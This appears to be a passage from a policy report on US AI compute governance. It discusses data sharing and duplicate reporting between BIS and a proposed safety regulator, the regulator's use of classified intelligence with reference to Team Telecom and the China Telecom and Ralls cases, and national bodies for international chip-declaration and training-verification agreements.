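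FRONTIER lets state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and risk summaries. If the regulator added BIS's license data to those files, dozens of state offices could end up with it. Private assessors would pose a similar problem. Congress should therefore name the safety regulator as an authorized recipient, subject its staff to the same penalties as BIS's staff, and forbid it to share individual license records outside the federal government without BIS's consent.

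A badly written condition on data sharing can block it for years. In 2010, Congress required some regulators to promise to cover certain legal costs before they could see US data on swaps (contracts to exchange payments based on things like interest rates). Many foreign regulators couldn't lawfully promise that, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2015.

### Ways to reduce duplication

Swap regulation also provides the best evidence of what happens when two agencies collect similar data. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those tied to a single company's securities or a narrow group of them. Firms began reporting to databases under the CFTC's rules at the end of 2012, but under the SEC's rules only in November 2021.

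Common identifiers would probably help the two agencies most. In March 2013, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said that the agency's staff couldn't find the "London Whale" trades, on which JPMorgan had lost more than $6 billion the year before, in its data. Firms had reported the trades but had filled in the same fields in different ways. Regulators later adopted standard codes for companies, trades and products. A chip registry would need the chips' serial numbers and a code for each company (the financial one would do), cluster and training run. If the cloud company and the developer both had to enter the same cluster code, a computer could match their reports in seconds.

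A single form and portal for both agencies would save companies work. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, with different definitions and deadlines. A bank whose data was stolen might have 36 hours to tell its banking regulator and four business days to tell investors, counted from different moments. The department recommended a model form and suggested looking into a single portal. Under the 2022 cyber reporting law, a company can skip the new report if it has already sent substantially similar information to another agency that has agreed to share it. AI companies could get the same exemption if the two agencies first agreed to share reports.

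**Joint rules** keep definitions consistent, but they are slow to write. Congress told the SEC and CFTC to define "swap" together within about a year, and they took two. The agencies also share a reporting form, which saves hedge fund advisers from filing twice. They revised it in 2024 and then repeatedly postponed the date for using the new version. A joint rule makes sense for units and codes, which should rarely change, but it would be a poor way to set a compute threshold that needs frequent updates.

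One agency could collect all the data and let the other read it. BIS is the obvious choice for chips abroad, since it already has the license files and can punish false statements. The safety regulator would have more use for records of domestic clusters, which it needs to check training reports. Whichever agency collects the data, the other should have a direct account on the system, because a busy or uncooperative office could delay requests for individual files by months.

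A memorandum of understanding is the quickest option, because the two agencies can sign one without congressional approval. It could require each agency to flag a mismatch between the registry and the reports within five days and settle it within 15. But either agency could withdraw, and neither would face a penalty for missing a deadline. It would work best as a temporary measure while Congress writes access rights and common units of measurement into law.

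The cost to companies is a weaker argument against duplicate reporting here than it is for cyber incidents. If 15 companies split BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year equally, each would spend about 333 hours on reports. At $200 an hour, that is roughly $67,000, the same as renting the Texas cluster for 20 minutes. Filing everything twice would inconvenience these companies but not harm them. Security is a better reason to avoid duplication, because a list of every large cluster would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, and a second copy would give them another place to steal it from.

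### The case for overlap

Two agencies may also catch more errors than one. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies can make government more reliable, much as a second set of brakes makes a car safer. If each agency notices 60 percent of false reports and they work independently, both miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84 percent.

That result holds only if the two agencies' checks are independent. If both read the same usage log and the developer has falsified it convincingly, the second agency adds nothing. Overlap can also make each agency less careful. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has warned that people who know about a backup may leave the work to it. If each agency's catch rate fell to 35 percent, the two together would catch about 58 percent, slightly less than a single careful agency would.

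Tax collection suggests that a second source of information matters more than a second agency. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report about 1 percent of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. Withholding explains part of the difference, but people misreport only around 6 percent of the income that banks and others report without withholding tax, such as interest and dividends.

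For the Texas cluster, the chip seller would similarly report the sale, the cloud company the rental and the developer the training run. If the developer claims 9 × 10^25 operations but the cloud company billed it for 80,000 chips over 43 days, an official has a reason to ask for the logs. One agency could make that comparison alone, as long as the reports came from different companies. Nvidia's tracking software would be a useful extra source, but it shouldn't be the only one because Nvidia profits from selling the chips.

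The two agencies should share the paperwork but carry out their own checks. BIS's officers could count chips at a foreign site while the safety regulator's evaluators read the developer's logs, and each team should record its findings before seeing the other's. If BIS counts 78,000 chips and the evaluators find 80,000 in use, the difference, which neither agency would have found alone, is worth investigating.

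## Using classified intelligence in a civilian regulator

Inspectors can count chips in Texas and sometimes in Malaysia, but China won't let them into its data centers. A compute authority would have to ask intelligence agencies how many advanced chips foreign companies hold and where, how smuggled chips reach those companies, and what the companies plan to train. It would also want to know whether anyone had stolen an American developer's model weights. Public records cover little of this. Satellite photographs show buildings and power lines but not what is in the racks, and estimates based on approved exports miss smuggled chips.

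### When a domestic decision depends on foreign facts

Suppose an American developer with 100,000 H100-class chips applies to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 87 days. The regulator wants the developer to spend 60 days fixing its security first. The developer objects that a Chinese company is starting a run of the same size today, so the delay would put a rival ahead.

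Analysts think the Chinese company has between 30,000 and 100,000 comparable chips. The American developer would finish on day 147, while the Chinese company would finish on day 87 with 100,000 chips or day 289 with 30,000. The regulator can't judge the objection without a better estimate.

War on the Rocks argues on commercial grounds that unpredictable pauses push businesses and governments toward Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. A regulator could check much of this from public prices and usage figures.

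Intelligence can also support delaying a model. It may reveal that a foreign spy service is already inside the developer's network, something the developer may not know. In that case, finishing the model sooner only gives the rival a copy sooner.

### What the regulator would have to set up

The regulator should arrange clearances first because they take so long. Access to satellite and communications intelligence usually requires a top-secret clearance with extra approvals, and the background investigation often takes more than six months. An academic on a two-year loan could spend a quarter of that time waiting. The regulator shouldn't require a clearance for every job, because clearances normally go only to US citizens and this would exclude many AI researchers. If 20 of the 97 people in the earlier staffing estimate had clearances, that would probably cover the leadership, a few reviewers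 and lawyers, and the security staff.

Cleared staff can read classified intelligence only in government-approved rooms with controlled entry and no phones, and on networks separate from the internet. A new agency would do better to borrow such a room at first than to build one. CAISI may already have some access. Its mission statement covers only unclassified evaluations, but *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), a blog post about a NIST announcement, reports that CAISI's May agreements with three developers allow testing in classified environments.

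The regulator would also need an intelligence liaison, an officer who knows which agency holds what information and can turn the regulator's concerns into questions analysts can answer. For example, analysts can try to estimate whether a particular company has more than 50,000 H100-class chips on one network, and say how confident they are, but "What is China planning?" is too broad for them to do much with.

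Raw reporting is the original intercept or agent's report, before analysts have compared it with other evidence. It can expose the source and is easy to misread, so most cleared staff should see only finished assessments. But the head of the regulator and one or two senior analysts should be able to ask for the raw reports behind an assessment that decides a case. The rules should also restrict what the regulator passes to intelligence agencies, so that developers' confidential files don't reach the NSA or the CIA just because a safety regulator collected them.

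Each assessment also needs an unclassified summary, which the intelligence agency should write at the same time. If the regulator asks for one only after making its decision, the agency has little reason to hurry.

### How Team Telecom works

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses classified intelligence in licensing without running an intelligence service. A carrier needs the FCC's authorization to operate international lines to or from the United States. The FCC refers applications with significant foreign ownership to a committee of the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense Departments, informally known as Team Telecom. In April 2020, President Trump gave the committee formal procedures in Executive Order 13913.

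The attorney general chairs the committee. The Director of National Intelligence supplies a liaison and must write a threat assessment for every application the committee reviews. The committee may show the FCC classified material without showing it to the applicant.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the applicant | Committee | No limit |
| Threat assessment | Director of National Intelligence | 30 days, during the initial review |
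| Initial review | Committee | 120 days from complete answers |
| Secondary assessment, if standard conditions won't remove the risk | Committee | 90 days |
| Objections to a proposed refusal | Advisers, including State, Treasury and Commerce | 21 days to object, 30 in all to settle it |
| Notice to the president | Attorney general | 7 days after a vote, then at least 15 before the FCC hears |
| Delivery to the FCC | A Commerce Department office | 7 days |

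If the members vote as soon as the objection period ends, a disputed refusal can take 269 days (120 + 90 + 30 + 7 + 15 + 7) to reach the FCC. The FCC then makes its own decision, for which the order sets no deadline.

HWG (2020), a law firm, warned that these limits could have little effect, because the committee can keep asking questions for months or years before the 120 days begin. The earlier, informal process could take years. China Mobile's application has a file number from September 2011, but the agencies didn't recommend refusing it until July 2018, according to the D.C. Circuit (2023). The FCC refused it in 2019.

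A developer can't wait nine months to start a 29-day training run. But the intelligence work takes only 30 days of that nine-month schedule, and most of the rest goes to review and negotiation among departments. The Director of National Intelligence could save more time by updating a standing estimate of foreign chips and training runs every quarter, so that each application needed only a short supplement.

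The order's test for a refusal would need to change too. The committee can recommend a refusal if it finds "credible evidence" of a risk to national security or law enforcement. Almost any frontier training run would meet that test, so an AI statute should specify how large the risk must be.

### The China Telecom revocation

In 2007, China Telecom's American subsidiary promised US security agencies that it would protect American customers' records, and the FCC made that promise a condition of the company's international authorizations. In April 2020, several departments recommended revoking the authorizations. The FCC asked the company to explain why the agency shouldn't begin proceedings, and the company replied with a 72-page brief. The FCC opened full proceedings that December, took public comments and another 62 pages of arguments from the company, and revoked the authorizations in November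 2021. The company could keep operating during those 19 months and had until January 2022 to stop.

The FCC found that the Chinese government could control the company and that the company could intercept or misroute American communications. It also found that the company had broken its promises, partly because people in China could still access the customer records. The government had also submitted secret surveillance evidence, which the FCC said supported its decision but wasn't necessary to it.

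Using the surveillance evidence added delays. The government had to notify the company that it would use the evidence, and then asked a federal district court to rule that it had collected the evidence lawfully. The court agreed and let the government keep the evidence secret. The D.C. Circuit vacated that ruling as moot in *USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022) because it had upheld the revocation without using the evidence.

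In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit relied only on the unclassified record to uphold the FCC's revocation of the company's authorization to provide telecom services in the United States. The judges also read the classified file for anything that might help the company, and found nothing. They held that the FCC could act before any harm had occurred, and that the company had no right to a live hearing because it didn't dispute the main facts. An AI developer that disputed what testers had seen its model do would have a better claim to a hearing.

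In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar revocation and inferred the FCC's power to revoke authorizations from its power to issue them. Another court might not make the same inference, so the statute should include a sentence that expressly grants the regulator the power to revoke.

### What a company must be shown

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, stopped construction, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Neither let Ralls see the evidence.

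The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. Before the president acted, the government had to:

- tell the company what it intended to do
- give the company the unclassified evidence
- let the company answer that evidence.

The government could withhold the classified evidence. Ralls had met CFIUS officials and answered their questions, but the judges considered this inadequate because the company couldn't respond to concerns nobody had explained to it. Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review* reports that the government later handed over unclassified material.

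### A refused training license

The court relied on the fact that Ralls already owned the wind farms. It contrasted settled property with rights that depend on a license the government can revoke at any time. A legal analysis on JD Supra calls the decision narrow because most buyers, unlike Ralls, notify CFIUS before they complete a purchase.

A developer applying to train a model is more like those buyers. It owns its chips, but a refusal leaves it free to use them for something else. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether applicants have a constitutional right to fair procedure before the government refuses them a license. An applicant's claim is stronger if the statute says the regulator must approve anyone who meets certain conditions. A developer whose license the regulator revokes during a training run would have an even stronger claim. Congress could avoid the question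 by giving every applicant the three *Ralls* protections.

Suppose the regulator refuses a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations because a foreign spy service is copying files from the developer's network. The regulator could tell the developer which systems the intruder had reached and when the intrusion began, without revealing how it knows. The developer could then hire investigators, dispute the finding, or move the run to a clean network.

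If even that much would expose the source, the regulator could brief one of the developer's lawyers or employees who has a security clearance. This is a poor substitute, because that person couldn't discuss the evidence with the engineers most likely to spot a mistake. A judge should therefore read the whole file, as the judges did in the China Telecom case.

A refusal based on a rival's progress would be harder to contest. The developer could read a summary with an estimate that the Chinese company has 30,000 chips, but it probably wouldn't know whether the figure was right. But it could point to public evidence the analysts had missed.

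The *Ralls* ruling also provides no check when secret evidence favors the developer. If the regulator approves a risky run because analysts think a Chinese company is only two months behind, nobody loses property, so no outsider has a right to see or answer the evidence. The regulator should have to publish an unclassified summary for these approvals too, and send the full version to Congress's intelligence committees.

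### Secrecy, steering and leaks

Secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold a regulator accountable. Critics have raised this objection to the classified test in the June 2026 executive order. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that the government might never release the benchmarks. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders still didn't know in October which models the unpublished framework covered or who had access to it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that a secret threshold moves decisions about access to models out of open politics. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI lead evaluation because it tests under public agreements.

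These are good arguments against secret criteria but weaker ones against secret facts. The FCC published its reasons for revoking China Telecom's authorizations even though some of the evidence was classified. An AI statute could require the regulator to publish its criteria and to make decisions that the unclassified record can support by itself. If the regulator had to rely on classified evidence, its head could certify this to Congress, which would then know how often it happened.

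Intelligence agencies could also steer the regulator by choosing what to share, and the regulator might never learn about an estimate they withheld. Judges defer heavily to the government on national security. The president could cut off an official's access by withdrawing a clearance, a decision that courts rarely review. The Director of National Intelligence also leads the Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune reported, so one official could help set AI policy and supply the evidence for it.

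Team Telecom is a partial answer, because the committee only makes recommendations and the FCC decides. A safety regulator could also ask the Energy Department's intelligence office for a second estimate, buy satellite images, and keep a record of analysts' forecasts. If the analysts predicted a Chinese model within three months and it took nine, the regulator could give their next warning less weight. The regulator would find it much harder to check a report that someone had stolen a developer's weights.

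A leak is a greater danger for a new agency than for an established one. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a huge number of secret files in 2013, other agencies still needed the NSA. They wouldn't need a new AI regulator, so they could stop sending it reports after a leak, especially if many of its staff came from AI companies and expected to return. To limit the risk, the regulator could begin with finished assessments that a few people read in another agency's secure room, and ask for raw reports after a year or two without a serious breach. Congress could also require the Director of National Intelligence to deliver each assessment within 30 days. This would prevent an agency from ending all sharing, though it might still hold back its most sensitive reports.

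### The advantage of the existing agencies

If intelligence were the only consideration, the existing agencies would be the better choice. Defense, State, Energy, Homeland Security and Treasury all have intelligence offices. BIS isn't part of the intelligence community, but it already receives reports on foreign buyers, and the CIA attends its review committees. A new commission might spend most of its first year getting clearances and secure rooms. Putting the regulator in the Energy Department, as S.2938 would do with its testing program, would shorten that wait.

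The advantage of having access to classified intelligence depends on how many decisions need it. Almost every decision on a sensitive chip export depends on who the foreign buyer is. The staffing estimate is based on an assumed 2,000 applications a year for advanced chips and 12 training runs a year that need approval. If a quarter of the training runs raised a question about foreign involvement, the safety regulator would need three intelligence assessments a year, which a committee like Team Telecom could easily supply. The need for intelligence is therefore a strong reason to leave chip exports with BIS and the departments that review its licenses, but a weak reason to give those agencies control of domestic training.

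## Acting as the national counterpart in an international agreement

Intelligence agencies have to estimate how many chips a Chinese company holds because China has no duty to report the number. An agreement to limit or monitor large training runs would create that duty. In return, the United States would have to declare its own clusters and let foreign inspectors check them.

Treaties bind governments, and an international inspectorate has no authority over a company in Texas. It can't fine the company for a false report or get a warrant to enter its buildings. Each country therefore needs a national body that can make companies count their chips. That body must also be able to collect the companies' declarations, escort the inspectors and punish anyone who lies to them. If a company breaks the agreement, other governments will expect the national body to explain what happened.

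### Two working models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons requires each one to run a national system of accounting for nuclear material. Plant operators record what comes in and what goes out, and regularly count what they have. The national system reports the figures to the IAEA, which looks for a gap:

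material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing count

Small gaps between recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material are normal in plants that handle powders and liquids, because measurements are imperfect. The IAEA worries more as the gap approaches a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). Countries can share the accounting, as EU members do through the European Commission. Britain gave the job to its nuclear safety regulator when it left the EU's system.

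The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to have a National Authority that deals with the other members and with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles industry. Chemical plants above certain thresholds declare last year's activities and next year's plans, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page. A plant that won't make more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in 2026 can tell BIS by December 14, which should spare it an inspection early next year. If a company refuses entry to inspectors, the Commerce Department can get a warrant.

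BIS had recorded 100 industry inspections under the treaty by 2009. It also runs industry compliance for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information about American nuclear activities and wider access to them. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles safeguards reporting by the reactors and fuel plants it licenses. The United States has given this kind of work to both an export-control agency and a safety regulator, so neither can claim to be the only one qualified.

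The chemical treaty also shows how long preparation can take. The United States ratified it on April 25, 1997, four days before it took effect, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). The first declarations were due within 30 days, but Congress didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998, and Commerce didn't issue its rules until the end of 1999. American industry's declarations were about three years late. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories. Congress might want similar exceptions for AI, but China could then insist on the same ones.

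### One declaration, from Texas to the inspectorate

Suppose an agreement requires operators of large data centers to declare their chips every quarter, and developers to declare training runs above 10^25 operations. A data center in Texas starts the quarter with 100,000 H100s. It receives 2,000 more and sends 1,250 failed chips to a repair depot. Its operator reports these figures and the chips' serial numbers to the national body.

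The national body compares the filing with the chip seller's delivery records and visits the site if the two don't match. It removes anything the agreement doesn't cover, such as customers' names, and sends the rest to the inspectorate.

The inspectorate calculates that the data center should have 100,000 + 2,000 − 1,250 = 100,750 chips. Its inspectors visit and find 100,350, so 400 are missing.

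Whether that gap matters depends on the threshold. Performing 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s, so 400 could do only an eighth of them. If the limit were 10^24, about 320 chips would be enough, and the gap could hide a violation. The national body would then have to count this site's chips to within about 0.3 percent instead of 3 percent.

The inspectorate sends its query to the national body, which gives the company ten days to answer. The company finds that a technician sent another 400 failed chips to the depot in the last week of the quarter and didn't update the log. Inspectors go to the depot, match 1,650 serial numbers, and close the query after the national body files a correction.

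If only 1,300 chips are at the depot, 350 are still missing. The national body has to trace them and penalize the company if it sold them secretly. If the chips never turn up, the inspectorate reports the gap to the member governments. The IAEA's board can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, but that would help little in a dispute between the United States and China, because both have a veto there.

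A correct chip count doesn't show what the chips were doing. The developer could save its model at regular intervals, so that inspectors can repeat a few randomly chosen segments of the training run and check that they get nearly the same result. If 5 percent of the segments are false, repeating 59 segments gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.95^59). For a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations divided into 10,000 segments, repeating 59 would take 1,000 H100s about 20 days. The national body would need a cluster that both governments trust. The test couldn't detect a second run on undeclared chips, so inspectors would still have to count chips.

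### What the compute proposals assume

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and monitor companies and clusters directly. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would first share test results and notices of planned training runs. Remote monitoring and visits to data centers would come later. The national body would need technical staff from the start, and eventually the legal power to let auditors in.

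A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow advanced chips to go only to countries whose domestic rules the agency had certified. It would begin with a unique number for each chip and a registry, then add random audits and records of every change of owner.

This is awkward for the United States, which has no compulsory domestic regime for the agency to certify. The United States could exempt itself because American companies design most of the chips, but Malaysia would reasonably ask why it needed a training regulator when the United States had none. Congress would probably have to create the domestic regime first.

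Belfield contrasts this agency with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify jurisdictions instead of monitoring individual projects. Aviation works somewhat like this. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't add new US routes until September 2023. The restriction hurt even careful airlines because of their government's failings, but it also gave them a good reason to press for a better regulator. Under such a system, foreign assessors would examine an American AI regulator's staff, budget and independence, and might be unimpressed if the president could dismiss its head at will.

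The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve each of these runs in writing. An international technical body would coordinate the work, but either country could veto its decisions.

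Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and enter it in a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and report planned chip transfers 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until someone certified its destruction, which would make it harder to divert working chips by reporting them as broken. At the Texas data center, 1,250 chips fail in a quarter, almost four times as many as an evader would need for a run of 10^24 operations in 90 days.

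The draft's articles on training and chips assign these duties to "each Party" without naming a national authority, though the work would be extensive. A run of 10^22 operations takes about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s, or roughly $14,000 at $2 an hour, so many university laboratories and startups would need approval. If American researchers planned 5,000 such runs a year and each took two days of an official's time, the reviews alone would occupy 50 people. The United States was three years late with its chemical declarations, so a 120-day deadline looks far too short unless the national body already exists. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist and suggest starting with transparency measures, which would at least give governments time to build that body.

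In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider ways to control the chips earlier, including placing inspectors and cameras inside chip factories. Most of this work would fall to Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, and the institute suggests a similar solution for AI in its draft.

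Scher and Thiergart also describe shared export controls that would in effect require a license from an international authority. BIS would then have to enforce that authority's decisions, an arrangement that both BIS and Congress would surely resist. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the arrangement could survive if a country later decided to break it.

A more cautious paper by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It notes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding workable arrangements will take testing with public authorities and industry. A national body could begin those tests before any treaty exists, for example by having a developer repeat segments of a small run while foreign observers watch.

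### Possible foreign counterparts

ControlAI proposes turning every country's AI safety institute into a licensing regulator. No major government has done this, and the existing bodies have very different powers.

| Body | Compulsory powers | What it can learn about compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
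| UK AI Security Institute | None; relies on companies' cooperation | Whatever developers choose to share |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can require security assessments and registration of public AI services | Little; the rules mainly concern content |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None; a network of research institutions | Whatever its members choose to share |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest to a working counterpart. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that offers its models in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. A developer in Texas that plans to sell its next model in France may therefore have to tell the Commission about a training run that no US federal law requires it to report. But the AI Office doesn't keep a register of chips, and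 EU member states issue their own export licenses, so it would need help from national governments to count clusters.

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in any government. The budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of public services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute could help design inspections and train other countries' inspectors, but it couldn't force a British data center to admit inspectors. Parliament would have to give that power to the institute or to another body.

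China has no obvious single counterpart. The Cyberspace Administration has legal authority over companies but is also the country's internet censor, so foreign governments might hesitate to send it details of their models. The China AI Safety and Development Association was set up in 2025 to represent China in discussions with other countries' safety institutes, but it can't inspect anyone. The industry ministry houses China's office for the Chemical Weapons Convention and has some experience with declarations and foreign inspectors, which makes it a plausible choice for counting chips.

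### Diplomacy in late 2026

China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. A warning is useful only if whoever is on duty when it arrives understands models and can reach someone with authority over the developer.

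At that meeting, on November 19, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would aim for human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister has presented Britain as an honest broker. The government is putting the international agreement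 ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it doesn't yet require at home.

None of these initiatives publicly includes a limit on training compute or a requirement to declare chips. An American counterpart would probably start by answering the alert line and comparing test methods, work that suits CAISI or a safety regulator much better than BIS.

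### Trust and leverage

An accurate Chinese chip register would probably list smuggled Nvidia chips. If BIS could read the serial numbers, it could trace the chips to their sellers and prosecute them. Chinese officials would expect this and leave those chips out, although hidden chips are the most important ones to find. The agreement could forbid the use of declarations in export cases and offer an amnesty for chips declared in the first few months. The amnesty would reward some smugglers but might still be worthwhile. China would find these commitments easier to believe if the agency reading the register did not also enforce export controls.

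Chinese officials are already suspicious. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks for exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Allies also have reason to worry, because Commerce's June letter to Anthropic also cut off the UK institute. A government that has lost access to a model overnight may not want the same department to manage a safety partnership.

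The chemical treaty is the best evidence against this worry. BIS enforces controls on chemical exports that go beyond the treaty, and Iran and other members have complained for years that such controls violate the treaty's promises on trade. The inspections continued anyway. Countries didn't have to trust BIS, because OPCW inspectors could check the plants. But chemical exports never mattered as much to US relations with a main treaty partner as chips do to relations with China, and a compute agreement would start without an experienced inspectorate.

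BIS's supporters can reply that trust isn't enough without something to offer. In Belfield's plan, countries would join mainly to get access to chips, and a safety regulator that can't approve shipments would have little to bargain with. This argument is strong for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where local companies need American licenses for advanced chips, but weaker for China. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip China can buy with a license, as Chinese companies try to build their own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought those companies were probably many years behind, so an offer of better chips might still tempt Beijing. The administration has ruled that out for now, so China's main reason to accept inspectors would be the chance to send its own to Texas.

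The United States would also keep its leverage from chip exports if another agency did the inspecting. A safety regulator could collect American declarations, escort foreign inspectors and assess other countries' regimes, and BIS could then refuse chips to any country that failed. The State Department would remain the formal point of contact, as it is for the Chemical Weapons Convention. BIS's treaty staff know how to prepare a company for inspectors and protect its trade secrets, so the new regulator should borrow some of them for the first year or two.

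This division would only partly reassure foreign governments, because both agencies would answer to the same president. The two roles already overlap in the Treasury Department. Bessent has been the public spokesman for the AI dialogue with China, and his department helped write BIS's rule on rented chips, which the administration announced in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.
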